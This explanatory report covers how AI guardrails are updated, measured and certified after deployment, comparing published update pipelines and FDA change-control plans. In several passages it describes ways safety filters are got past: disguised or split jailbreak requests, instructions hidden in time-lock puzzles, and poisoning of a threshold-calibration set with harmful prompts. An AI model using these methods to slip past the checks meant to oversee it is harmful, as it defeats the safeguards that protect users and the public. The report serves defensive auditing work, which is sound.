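# Auditing and certifying guardrails that keep updating after deployment

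## What an updating guardrail is and who needs to check it

A guardrail is a filter that screens an AI model's inputs, outputs or both, and can block an item before it reaches the model or the user. In *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why*, Burt, Maietta and Posniewski compare guardrails to content moderation on social media and note that most off-the-shelf models have them. The simplest guardrails are lists of banned words. Most of the serious ones are classifiers, which are separate, usually smaller models trained to tell harmful text from harmless text. Because the filter sits outside the main model, its developer can change it without retraining that model. Many developers now do so after release, some within a day of a new attack.

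Updates make it difficult to vouch for a guardrail. Suppose a laboratory tests and certifies one in March, and by June the developer has changed it nine times. The certificate is still accurate about the March version, but nobody runs that version any more. An update here means any change that can alter the guardrail's decisions, even if it looks small to the engineer who makes it.

### From a request to a verdict

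OpenAI's free moderation service shows the usual steps. An application sends the service a piece of text, such as a question about how to shoplift. A classifier returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories of harm, where a higher score means more confidence that the text belongs in the category (shoplifting falls under "illicit"). It also returns a single yes-or-no flag. OpenAI tells customers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy and not as an automatic blocking decision, so the customer compares the score with a threshold and blocks the text if the score reaches it. If the shoplifting question scores 0.62, a customer with a threshold of 0.5 blocks it, and one with a threshold of 0.7 allows it. The final decision to allow or block an item is the verdict. The service can score the main model's reply in the same way, and even a polite refusal may trigger the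 flag if it discusses the harmful subject.

Every verdict has one of four outcomes. The table uses invented numbers for 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful.

| | Guardrail blocks | Guardrail allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 90 (true positives) | 10 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Harmless requests | 99 (false positives) | 9,801 (true negatives) | 9,900 |

The basic measures follow from these counts:

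- True positive rate, also called recall: the share of harmful items blocked, 90 / 100 = 90%.
- False positive rate: the share of harmless items wrongly blocked, 99 / 9,900 = 1%.
- Precision: the share of blocked items that are harmful, 90 / (90 + 99) = 47.6%.
- F1: the harmonic mean of precision and true positive rate, 2 × 0.476 × 0.9 / (0.476 + 0.9) = 0.623, or 62.3 on a scale of 0 to 100.

This guardrail wrongly blocks only one in a hundred harmless requests, but more than half of its blocks are mistakes because harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1. On a test set of 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless requests, it would block the same share of each, but its precision would rise to 98.9% and its F1 score to 94.2. An auditor therefore learns little from an F1 score without knowing the mix of harmful and harmless requests in the test set.

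The false positive rate has a similar weakness, since it depends on which harmless items the tester picks. In *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), one text guardrail's block rate was 87 percentage points higher for harmful items than for ordinary harmless ones. The gap shrank to 22 points when the harmless items were chosen to be hard to tell from harmful ones.

Lowering the threshold blocks more content, both harmful and harmless. Developers usually choose a threshold that gives a fixed false positive rate, such as 1%, and accept the resulting true positive rate, or recall. Some guardrails give them few usable thresholds to choose from. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a guardrail that reasons in text before its verdict, and whose scores were 0 or 1 in 99.8% of cases. At a false positive rate of 1%, it kept only about a tenth of its recall.

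### What can change after release

The most obvious part is the classifier's weights, the numbers that training sets. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), developers of a traditional classifier label thousands of examples under a policy, and the classifier learns the policy's boundary from those examples alone. Changing the policy therefore requires retraining the classifier.

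Some newer guardrails, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models, take the text of the written policy as an input along with each item they classify. Editing one paragraph of the policy can therefore change verdicts immediately, without any change to the model's weights. OpenAI uses a similar tool internally, and often launches a product under stricter policies that it then adjusts as it learns more about the risks.

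Changing a single number, the threshold, changes every verdict whose score lies between the old value and the new one. Rules, such as lists of permitted and forbidden subjects, can matter just as much. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) reports error counts for a production system under several sets of lists. Adding a list of permitted requests cut false approvals from 249 to 99 and left wrongful blocks at 37. Using both permitted and forbidden lists cut false approvals to 20 but raised wrongful blocks to 82. Some guardrails compare each request with stored examples of known attacks, and adding one example can change the verdict on every request that resembles it.

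How often these parts change matters as much as which ones change. A locked guardrail keeps all of them fixed. With batch updates, the developer collects new attacks or complaints, builds a new version and releases it, so there is a specific version to test before each release. A continuously updating guardrail changes in response to the traffic it receives, without releases, so there may be no earlier version to go back to unless someone records its state.

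Even a "locked" guardrail's error rate can change when the main model is updated, though. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, froze a guardrail and its threshold and then replaced the main model. Their guardrail was a probe, a small classifier that reads the main model's internal activations instead of the text. They had set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. Across 18 comparisons on public model releases, the false positive rate at least doubled in ten and fell by half or more in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. On the traffic in the table above, that rate would block roughly 1,500 harmless requests instead of 99.

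AUROC, a common check, would have missed this problem. It measures the chance that a random harmful item scores higher than a random harmless one, and it moved by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18 comparisons. If every score rises by the same amount, AUROC does not change because the ranking is the same, but more harmless prompts cross the threshold. A guardrail that reads only text does not have this weakness, although the replies it judges will change with the main model. If the guardrail is a probe, a claim that it is locked has to cover the model it reads as well.

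### The case for updating, and how far Gödel supports it

Guardrails usually need updating because attackers keep finding wordings that get past the filter. In June 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gave a much stronger reason when it announced a proof by its senior scientist Apostol Vassilev that for every finite set of guardrails, some prompt exists that will defeat it. NIST presented the proof as grounds for moving from "one and done" security to continuous monitoring and updating. The proof first appeared in a preprint, *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), and the journal *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the final article in May 2026 (Vassilev, 2026).

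Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent, fixed set of rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Vassilev uses Gregory Chaitin's later version of the theorem, which is about checkers, programs that take a statement and a proposed proof and accept the proof if it is valid. Vassilev treats guardrails as checkers.

For any number n, the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits" is true of infinitely many prompts x that the policy forbids. This is because there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, since anyone can pad a bad prompt with harmless words, but only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. Suppose a program searches through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, and outputs the first x for which the checker accepts a proof of the statement. Writing n down takes only about log₂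 n bits and the rest of the program has a fixed length, so for large n the program is far shorter than n bits. If it ever output a prompt x, the statement about x would therefore be false. So a reliable checker never accepts such a proof for large n, which means there are true statements about forbidden prompts that it cannot verify.

But these truths concern the length of computer programs, not whether a prompt is harmful, and a guardrail can block a request without knowing how short a program could print it. The search also runs through the forbidden prompts in order of length, which assumes a procedure that lists them. Such a procedure would itself provide a perfect filter, because it could list the forbidden prompts up to the length of the incoming request and check whether the request is among them. A cruder counterexample is a filter that blocks everything. It is a finite set of rules,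 and no prompt gets past it. Such a filter is useless, but Vassilev's theorem puts no condition on harmless requests that would exclude it.

So the analogy with Gödel applies to proof but not to evasion. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) makes only the narrower claim that no fixed formal verifier can certify every policy-compliant item once the items are complex enough.

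Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove a better-founded limit on filtering in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*. If a model can produce any finite string, a filter that never wrongly blocks or allows an output is possible for decidable policies and for no others. A policy is decidable if some algorithm finishes with the right answer for every string. A ban on listed phrases is decidable, but a ban on programs that would do something harmful when run is not, for the same reason that no algorithm can determine whether any given program will halt. Under an undecidable policy, every filter is wrong about infinitely many outputs.

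Amer and colleagues acknowledge that this settles little in practice. Real outputs have a maximum length, and any policy on a finite set of strings can be decided with a lookup table, though the table may be impossibly large. The theorem also doesn't set a lower bound on the average error. Suppose a finite set of strings covers more than 99.9% of traffic. A filter that passes the permitted strings in that set and blocks everything else misses nothing harmful and wrongly blocks less than 0.1% of traffic. No general method builds such filters for undecidable policies, but a very good filter can still exist for one.

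In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) require the filter to pass harmless prompts, which rules out one that blocks everything. They then hide a harmful instruction in a time-lock puzzle, which takes a set amount of computing time to solve. The main model has time to solve it, but a much faster filter does not and, under standard cryptographic assumptions, cannot tell the prompt from a harmless one. Ball and colleagues accept that the models in their proof are contrived, but real filters normally use much less computation than the models they protect.

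None of these theorems favours an updated guardrail over a frozen one, because a finite set of rules is still finite after one more is added. Vassilev does not claim otherwise. He argues for updates on economic grounds. A prompt that beat the old rules may fail against the new ones, and enough searching and patching could make a new attack cost more than most attackers can pay. He pairs updates with constant red-teaming (attacks by friendly testers) and plans for quick recovery when an attack succeeds. This advice is sensible, but it rests on a claim about attackers' budgets that only evidence from real attacks can support.

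### The case for freezing

People can study a frozen guardrail at length. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) describes a method for proving whether a classifier blocks everything inside a defined region of its internal representation, and reports gaps in every classifier tested. Such a proof depends on the exact weights, so someone has to redo it after retraining.

Attackers can also exploit updates. Shire and Kim found that resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts returned the false positive rate to its target, but that reset is itself an update. With 1,000 stored prompts and a 1% target, the threshold depends on the ten highest scores. When the researchers replaced ten of the stored prompts with high-scoring harmful ones, the threshold rose to match, and the guardrail then flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. Freezing the guardrail prevents this attack but leaves every known vulnerability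 unfixed, so few developers facing active attackers would choose it for long.

### Who needs to check, and what they need to know

Suppose that after an update, the guardrail in the table blocks 94 of the 100 harmful requests instead of 90, still with 99 false positives. The totals don't show that it now catches eight harmful requests it used to miss, but lets through four that it used to block.

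A regulator wants to know whether the level of protection it approved still holds. If the approved minimum was 90%, it appears to hold, provided the old and new figures come from comparable tests. To check this, the regulator needs the approved minimum, the make-up of the test set and a result for the version now in service.

The total matters little to a red team, whose findings are particular attacks. An update may block one of those attacks and again allow another that the developer had fixed months ago. Unless the team knows which version it attacked, it cannot tell whether an attack failed because of a fix or by chance.

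Customers want to know what an update changed, since the 99 harmless requests blocked today may not be the same 99 as last week. They may also have to explain an old verdict to a user who complains or to a court, which requires the version, score, threshold and policy text that applied on the day. Updates can create work for customers too. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation service, and warns that customers who rely on its scores may need to recalibrate their own policies. Burt and colleagues, who work for the vendor Luminos.AI, advise governance teams to ask how consistent a guardrail is, what evidence exists that it works and what happens when it fails. If the guardrail updates, the answers should be dated because they may change.

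### What a certificate can cover

Amer and colleagues want anyone giving an assurance to identify the policy, the outputs it covers and the evidence behind the assurance, and to separate what has been proved from what has been measured. They also want that person to state who can respond if the assurance's assumptions are challenged. Where a policy is undecidable, they recommend setting a tolerated error rate for a stated pattern of use and a stated adversary. An updating guardrail also raises the question of what object is being certified.

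A certificate can cover a single version of the guardrail, including its weights, threshold, rules, stored examples and policy text, as well as the main model if the guardrail reads that model's activations. This is the easiest claim to test and retest, but it doesn't cover the guardrail after its next update.

A certificate can instead cover the update procedure: the kinds of change a developer may make, the tests each change must pass and what happens to one that fails. Medical-device regulators already authorise such plans. The certificate can stay valid through many updates, but it is only indirect evidence about the current guardrail, because a developer can follow the procedure and still release a worse guardrail if the tests miss the fault.

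Or the certificate can cover the running service, meaning the verdicts users get over some period, whichever versions produce them. This comes closest to what the public cares about, but it requires measurement for as long as the certificate lasts. Anthropic's published figures from real traffic suggest what the evidence might look like. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that its guardrail raised refusals by 0.38% on 5,000 sampled conversations, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports refusal rates from the first week after deployment. But a refusal rate counts right and wrong blocks together. The guardrail in the table has a refusal rate of 1.89% (189 in 10,000). If that rate doubled overnight, an operator could not tell from it alone whether an attack had begun or an update had gone wrong.

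## How deployed guardrails learn from new attacks

To certify an update procedure, an auditor has to find out what starts an update, who approves it, what data it leaves behind and whether the developer can restore the earlier state. The answers depend mostly on which part of the guardrail changes. Developers may retrain the whole classifier, adjust a small share of its weights, add a new classifier beside the old ones, or leave the weights unchanged and edit written rules and stored examples.

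### Sangfor's pipeline

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes SESG (Self-Evolving Safety Guardrails), which the security company Sangfor uses to update its commercial guardrail. The guardrail is a small, 1.7-billion-parameter language model. It labels each conversation harmful or harmless, and adds a category of harm and a written reason.

An update starts with something the guardrail missed, which may be a new jailbreak technique or a new category of harm. A jailbreak technique disguises a familiar harmful request, for example by rewriting it in classical Chinese. A request in a new category needs no disguise because the training data never covered the subject. Sangfor's defensive security staff, the "blue team", collect new techniques from customers, internal attack exercises, research papers and security forums. Sangfor learns about new categories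 mainly from customers, such as a bank that notices gambling requests getting through.

SESG also looks for categories that nobody has reported. It turns each conversation x into a vector φ(x) and averages its distance from the ten nearest training examples x′:

s(x) = (1/10) Σ [1 − cos(φ(x), φ(x′))]

SESG treats a conversation as unusual if it scores higher than 99% of the training examples scored the same way. It groups similar unusual conversations and sends a group to the blue team once the group has at least 30 conversations. The team then decides whether the group shows a new harm, a harmless change in what customers talk about, or noise.

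The blue team must confirm a threat before any update goes ahead. The team then writes an evidence package with a description, at least 30 examples and a boundary between harmful and harmless cases. For gambling, a text is harmful if it advances gambling, so a betting system counts as harmful but a warning about betting does not. An auditor should read this boundary closely because SESG uses it both to write the training examples and to check their labels. If the boundary were badly drawn, both would be wrong and the check would not reveal the error.

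Next, several commercial language models write about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half harmless, usually in Chinese and English. For a jailbreak technique, they work out rewriting rules from the evidence and apply them to plain requests that Sangfor has already labelled, keeping each request's label. For a new category, they imitate the examples and write harmless texts on the same subject. One harmful gambling example is a question about which staking system is more scientific for a dice game, and a harmless one is a question about how banks can detect illegal flows of money. Without the harmless examples, the guardrail could learn to block everything in classical Chinese, or everything about money.

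A validation stage checks the format and label of every example, as well as the batch as a whole. For a jailbreak technique, the batch must cover all ten of Sangfor's harm categories, and between 20% and 30% of the harmless examples must be close to the boundary. Examples that fail go back for rewriting.

SESG then selects which examples to keep by running the live guardrail on each one eight times. An example is hard if the guardrail gets it wrong even once, or if the guardrail's average confidence is 0.8 or lower. SESG keeps every hard example, plus one easy example for every four hard ones on the side the guardrail handles worse and one for every two on the side it handles better.

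The totals that Ming and colleagues give for gambling imply about 1,520 hard harmful examples and 560 hard harmless ones. SESG therefore kept another 380 easy harmful examples and 280 easy harmless ones, for a total of 2,740 out of 4,000. A guardrail trained on this selection reached an F1 score of 98.61, compared with 90.06 for the hard examples alone and 97.32 for all 4,000. Swapping the rates for easy harmful and easy harmless examples raised wrongful blocks from 6 to 32 of the 399 harmless test items. On role-play jailbreaks, the selection and the full batch scored almost the same. The selection mainly saves training time, and the savings add up because every later round reuses the data.

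Finally, SESG trains a new guardrail from the base model, Qwen3-1.7B, on the data kept from every round so far. Ming and colleagues give this starting point in their account of the training stage and in their results, but in their overview they say training starts from the live guardrail. An auditor should check the training logs to see which is correct, because starting from the base model lets Sangfor discard a bad round without leaving traces in the weights. If the new version misses fixed score thresholds, SESG trains it further or generates new data, and after two failures a person takes over.

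### How fast it works and what it has fixed

A round takes about 16 hours: two hours of staff time, five to generate examples, three to validate and select them, and six to train on eight H100 chips. Two of the six rounds that Ming and colleagues describe in detail needed an extra training stage, which brought them to 24 hours. Sangfor's staff took between 40 and 90 hours per threat to do the same work by hand. Ming and colleagues estimate that the time saved is roughly four-fifths, but that fits only the slowest manual cases, since a 16-hour round saves 82% of 90 hours but only 60% of 40. They also count time only from when the blue team begins to confirm a threat, which leaves out any time attackers had already been using it.

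From April to June 2026, Sangfor faced 15 new threats, and SESG closed 14 of them. The remaining threat was an attack in a language with little training data, in which the models that write the examples were weak. The staff had previously managed at most three or four threats a month.

This is good evidence that SESG can quickly produce versions that pass Sangfor's tests. It is weaker evidence that those versions stop attackers, because "closed" means a version met Sangfor's own thresholds, and the published test sets for new threats come mostly from Sangfor's traffic. SESG also handles only single requests and single exchanges, so the record doesn't cover attacks spread over a long conversation.

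It is less clear who approves a release. Ming and colleagues write that people step in only to confirm a threat or to take over a failed round. Yet they also mention a "release review" that new threats must clear, without explaining who does the review or what would lead to a refusal. If nobody can refuse a release, meeting the test thresholds is the only approval it needs, and an auditor should examine the thresholds as the approval criteria.

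### AdaptiveGuard: learning from whatever looks unfamiliar

*AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a guardrail that updates without a person triggering it. It updates when a prompt is "out of distribution", meaning unlike the data it was trained on. The guardrail, developed with the toll-road operator Transurban, is a version of GPT-2 with 137 million parameters.

To measure this, AdaptiveGuard turns each prompt into a vector f(x) taken from the model's second-to-last layer. From the training data it has the average vector μ for safe prompts and for unsafe ones, and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the vectors normally vary in each direction. The Mahalanobis distance of a prompt from class c is

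d(x) = √[(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)]

The formula measures distance in units of normal variation. Suppose the vectors typically vary by 2 units in one direction and, independently, by 0.5 in another. A prompt 2 units from the average then has a distance of 1 if it lies in the first direction and 4 if it lies in the second. AdaptiveGuard takes the smaller of the prompt's distances to the safe and unsafe averages, and learns from the prompt if that distance exceeds a threshold. The best threshold in testing was the value that the distances of 99% of training prompts fall below.

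The update uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each original weight matrix W and adds a trained correction BA, the product of two thin matrices. Yang and colleagues chose an inner dimension of 32, so the correction to a 768-by-768 matrix has 49,152 numbers to train instead of 589,824.

Yang and colleagues tested ten jailbreak techniques, with 105 prompts for each. The detector caught 95.5% of the jailbreaks, and 96.8% of the prompts it flagged were jailbreaks. AdaptiveGuard then learned from one prompt at a time, and reached its best block rate on 50 unseen prompts after a median of two updates. The technique it learned most slowly took 38. On ordinary prompts like those it had trained on, its median F1 score afterwards was still 85. Retraining all the weights instead of using LoRA gave a score of 80, so LoRA's small correction does seem to protect what the guardrail had already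 learned.

The tests were easier than real use would be, though. Every prompt in the updates was a known jailbreak, whereas in real use a flagged prompt is known only to be unusual, and Yang and colleagues describe no step for deciding whether it is also harmful. Their block rate counts only attacks, and the harmless prompts they used to check for damage were all in ordinary language, so a guardrail that learned to block anything in Zulu or in Base64 (a way of encoding text) could have scored perfectly.

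In the main tests, Yang and colleagues also reset the guardrail before each attack technique. In another test, they ran one guardrail through all ten techniques in sequence, and it blocked every test prompt for each technique just after learning it. They conclude that the guardrail remembers earlier attacks, but they don't report retesting it on the first technique after it had learned the tenth.

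Ming and colleagues later compared AdaptiveGuard with SESG on six new threats, and AdaptiveGuard's detector never triggered on two of them. One was false claims about territory, such as a question about hot pot that assumes Chongqing belongs to South Korea. AdaptiveGuard's F1 score there was 18.80, which would mean catching only about one harmful item in ten even with no false positives. The other was dangerous safety advice, such as turning on an exhaust fan during a gas leak, where its F1 score was 70.05. Both categories use ordinary wording, so the detector did not flag the inputs as unusual and the guardrail did not learn from them.

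The comparison deserves some caution because Ming and colleagues were testing a rival to their own system. But Sangfor's own guardrail scored only 21.56 on the territorial claims before its update. Both guardrails did poorly on the category at first, and Sangfor's improved because people confirmed the gap and started an update round. An auditor should therefore ask how each past threat was discovered, since customer complaints can reveal threats that the automatic trigger missed and that its log doesn't show.

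### Adding a specialist and freezing the rest

A developer can also leave the old classifiers alone and train a new one for the new threat. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail of this kind, RouteGuard. A language model, the router, reads each conversation and identifies the kinds of threat it may involve. It then sends the conversation to the matching experts, which are small classifiers for agent safety, cybersecurity, physical harm, non-violent misconduct and social risks. The guardrail reports every violation these experts find. If the router identifies no threat, the guardrail allows the conversation.

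To add a threat to RouteGuard, the developer trains a new expert, freezes the old ones and updates the router on a 20% sample of data from all the domains. Mo and colleagues introduced five domains one after another. Single classifiers trained on each domain in turn became worse at naming the type of violation, while RouteGuard kept more of its accuracy. When all the training data was available at once, the modular design had little advantage, with an average F1 score over the categories of 71.0 against 70.5 for the best single classifier. But it did better on data from sources left out of training.

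The frozen experts make an update easier to audit. The auditor can confirm that they haven't changed by comparing their files before and after. Because the guardrail reports whatever any expert finds, a new expert can add blocks but cannot remove them. The auditor still has to retest old threats through the whole system. If the guardrail now misses a threat it used to catch, the router must have stopped sending it to the right expert. New wrongful blocks could come from either the router or the new expert.

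The router also needs its sample from every domain, as Mo and colleagues acknowledge, so a developer who has deleted earlier training data can't update the router this way.

### Editing rules and memories

Some guardrails keep their weights fixed and change the text that the model reads alongside each request. In *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026), users report mistakes and a language model turns the reports into written rules. One rule allows people in confidential jobs to share general public information.

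A rule based on one report may be wrong, so LiSA counts how often later evidence supports it (s) and contradicts it (c). It then uses a low quantile of the Beta(1 + s, 1 + c) distribution as its confidence in the rule, and withholds broad rules whose confidence falls below a threshold. For example, at the 5% quantile with no contradicting evidence, one supporting case gives a confidence of 0.22 and twenty give 0.87. When Kim and colleagues flipped 20% of the reported labels, LiSA's F1 score was 91.7 with this safeguard and 85.4 without it.

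*MEMBRANE* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail with a memory, where each entry pairs the conditions for blocking a request with those for allowing a similar harmless one. People can read and delete individual entries, which they can't do with a classifier's weights. Choi and colleagues updated the memory on live streams of an attack it had no entries for, using a second model to judge which verdicts were mistakes. F1 rose clearly on 11 of the 12 streams, but wrongful refusals also rose on 11. In one stream of persuasion attacks, the share that succeeded fell from 73.9% to 34.5%, while refusals of harmless tasks rose from 5.1% to 17.0%, which an operator tracking only attacks would have missed.

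A guardrail can update even when it hasn't failed. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a guardrail that searches for new jailbreak datasets and research papers on a schedule, such as weekly or monthly, and adds examples and summaries to its stored knowledge. But *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) warns that unrestricted writing to memory gives attackers a lasting way to attack the system.

### What the large laboratories disclose

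Under a 2025 safeguards plan, Anthropic protects its Claude models with classifiers that block harmful uses in real time and more powerful ones that search for jailbreaks offline. In January 2026, Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* presented a redesign, after testing had found two kinds of attack that beat the earlier version. One splits harmful information into pieces that look harmless. In the new design, a first classifier passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger one that reads both the request and the reply.

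When Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 returned at the start of July 2026, it had a new classifier aimed at a jailbreak technique that had prompted US export controls. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards* (Montti, 2026) notes that it might also cause false positives. On 7 August, Anthropic announced a change to the model's biology classifiers so that they interfere less with harmless questions. In Anthropic's tests, the system fell back to a restricted response 85% less often on biology questions, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic优化Claude Fable 5模型生物安全机制，减少85%误拦截* (2026).

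Neither figure is enough to judge an update. The 99% applies to one known technique and doesn't predict how the classifier will handle variations on it. The 85% is a refusal rate, which counts correct and mistaken blocks together, so an auditor would also need the true positive rate on harmful biology requests before and after the change.

A jailbreak report may not call for an update. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic examined a researcher's examples and concluded that Fable 5 had not produced some of them, and that the rest contained only general public information. The company also reviewed recent usage and found no sign that anyone had got past its safeguards to produce dangerous content. An auditor should see the reports that a developer dismissed as well as those it acted on, because a wrongly dismissed report does not appear in the update log.

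An update log also doesn't show where a guardrail runs. Anthropic's biology classifiers were off for contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026, a gap the company disclosed in its August 2026 risk report. The Next Web covered it in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. An auditor who approved every version of those classifiers could still have missed that they were off for these chats.

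OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes how the company looks for weaknesses through automated monitoring backed by human reviewers, and through expert red teams that attack the whole system. To audit the fixes at either company, an outsider would also need the date of each update, the name of whoever approved it, and test results for the versions before and after it.

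### Update order and the way back

The table lists what the published designs offer an auditor. Several entries depend on the operator keeping records that the software may not keep.

| Design | What starts an update | Who or what approves it | What an auditor can inspect | How to restore an earlier state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SESG | A threat that the blue team confirms | The blue team at the start, then score thresholds and a release review | Evidence package, labelling instructions, training examples | Redeploy a saved version, or drop a batch and retrain |
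| AdaptiveGuard | A prompt beyond the distance threshold | No approval step described | Flagged prompts, their distances, the LoRA weights | Remove the LoRA weights to get the original; reload saved copies for later states |
| RouteGuard | A developer's decision to cover a new threat | No approval step described | The new expert, its data, the router's sample | Restore the old router and remove the new expert |
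| LiSA | User reports, at periodic refreshes | Confidence thresholds for broad rules | Reports, rules and evidence counts | Reload a saved memory |
| MEMBRANE | A second model's judgement of an exchange | Automatic checks on format, duplicates and capacity | Readable memory entries | Reload a saved memory |

Restoring an earlier state is harder for designs that build each update on the last, because the result depends on the order of the updates. Suppose a guardrail has one adjustable number that starts at 0, and each update moves it halfway to the best value for the latest attack. That value is 1 for attack A and 0 for attack B. If A comes first, the number moves to 0.5 and then back to 0.25. If B comes first, it stays at 0 and then moves to 0.5. Retraining from the start on equal amounts of data from both attacks would give 0.5 in either order.

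Yang and colleagues report results for one of the more than 3.6 million orders in which ten attacks can arrive. With no early stopping, that run involved 492 updates of one prompt each, and every update changed the guardrail slightly. To examine the guardrail as it stood after the 300th update, an auditor needs either a saved copy or the exact training settings and the first 300 prompts in order.

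Retraining from a base removes most of this dependence on the order of threats, but SESG retains some. The live guardrail chooses which examples to keep, so a different order would have produced a different guardrail and therefore different training data. LiSA, by Kim and colleagues, faces a similar problem with written rules. It reorganises its whole memory at each refresh, using all the reports so far, because simply adding rules would leave overlaps and make the memory depend on the order of the reports. But it carries over existing rules, along with the evidence counts for the broad rules that survive, so the memory still depends partly on its history.

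This matters most when a developer discovers a bad update several rounds late. Sangfor could delete the bad batch and retrain, but guardrails trained on that batch would already have chosen the examples in every later batch. To undo that influence, Sangfor would have to repeat the later selections, which requires the examples that SESG generated and then discarded, so an auditor should ask the developer to keep them. With AdaptiveGuard, the operator would have to go back to a copy saved before the bad update and repeat all the good updates that followed.

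Deleting a bad entry from a memory may not undo all its effects. MEMBRANE consults its existing entries when it decides whether to create, change or delete one, so a bad entry can shape others before anyone removes it. Restoring a dated copy of the whole memory from before the bad entry avoids this problem, and the copies take little storage because the memory is only text.

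## Approving future changes in advance: the medical-device model

Medical regulators have worked on a similar problem since at least 2019. Software that looks for disease in chest scans can improve as its maker collects more scans, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises only the version it has reviewed. A manufacturer that later makes a significant change normally has to apply again and wait for a decision, so retraining the software every few months would mean applying almost constantly.

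The FDA's solution is the predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The manufacturer lists the changes it expects to make and how it will test each one, and the FDA reviews this plan together with the device. Once the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without applying again, as long as it follows the plan.

### How the scheme developed

The FDA proposed the idea in 2019 and Congress wrote it into law in December 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. Under section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a change that is consistent with an authorised plan needs no new application. The section covers two routes to the US market, 510(k) and premarket approval. On the 510(k) route, a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Premarket approval is a fuller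 review for the riskiest devices. The FDA also accepts plans on a third route, De Novo, for low- and moderate-risk devices that have no equivalent on the market.

FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a public webinar, explains that section 515C applies to all types of device, with or without AI, and took effect without further rules. Plans are optional, so a manufacturer can still apply for each change instead.

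FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) contains the detailed advice for AI devices. The agency published a draft in April 2023 and the final version in December 2024. It reissued the guidance on 18 August 2025, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens. The reissue removed references to Biden-era AI policy, according to the consultancy newsletter *RA/QA News Roll* (The FDA Group, 2025). The 2024 text had several, including a citation of the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and definitions of AI and machine learning taken from a 2023 executive order.

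The reissue seems to have left the scheme unchanged. FDA's summary of it, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), describes the same three parts of a plan. Ballard Spahr (2025), another law firm, lists the same expectations about labelling, record-keeping, monitoring and rollback. The 2024 text therefore remains a good guide to the details. Neither version binds manufacturers, although section 515C does.

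### What a plan contains

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples resembles a guardrail. Software in an intensive care unit monitors patients' heart rhythm, blood pressure and oxygen levels, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain the software on more data so that it raises fewer false alarms. The manufacturer must show that the false-alarm rate has fallen significantly and that sensitivity (the true positive rate) is still within a fixed margin of the original device's. A guardrail developer has the same task when trying to reduce wrongful blocks without missing more attacks.

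The plan for such a device has three parts. The first, the description of modifications, lists each change the manufacturer intends to make, the reason for it and the performance it should achieve. The FDA recommends limiting the plan to a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. "Retrain on new data from the same kind of patient to reduce false alarms" could qualify, but "improve the model" would be too vague. Manufacturers can also plan for new sources of input, such as another make of scanner, or for better performance in a group of patients on whom they had little data. Every change must stay within the device's intended use.

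The modification protocol describes how the manufacturer will make and test each change. Each of its four components has an obvious counterpart for guardrails.

| Component | What a device manufacturer sets out | Counterpart for a guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Data management | How it will collect and label new data, and keep test data away from developers | Where attack examples come from, who labels them, and who can see the test items |
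| Re-training | Which parts of the model may change, and what triggers retraining | Which weights, thresholds or stored examples may change, and after what event |
| Performance evaluation | Measures, statistical tests and acceptance criteria | Minimum true positive rate and maximum false positive rate |
| Update procedures | How it will deliver the update, inform users, monitor results and, if necessary, roll back | Release steps, notice to customers, and checks on live traffic |

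The manufacturer fixes the acceptance criteria before it builds the update, so it can't choose a standard to fit the finished version. The FDA also suggests a table that links every planned change to its own methods under all four components, so a change with no test of its own leaves an empty cell.

The protocol must also cover updates that fail. The FDA wants manufacturers to commit to recording any update that fails its criteria and keeping it out of use if they cannot resolve the failure. Manufacturers may test again if an investigation traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan. This exception is reasonable, since a failure caused by a corrupted test file is not evidence against the update. But manufacturers could also use it to keep retesting until an update passes, so the record needs to include the failures and the reason for each retest.

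The third part of the plan is the impact assessment, in which the manufacturer compares the device with and without each change, describes the benefits and risks, and explains how the tests in the protocol control those risks. The manufacturer must also consider how the changes affect one another and what their combined effect would be. This matters for a guardrail because retraining can shift the scores that the threshold was set for.

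### One plan in practice

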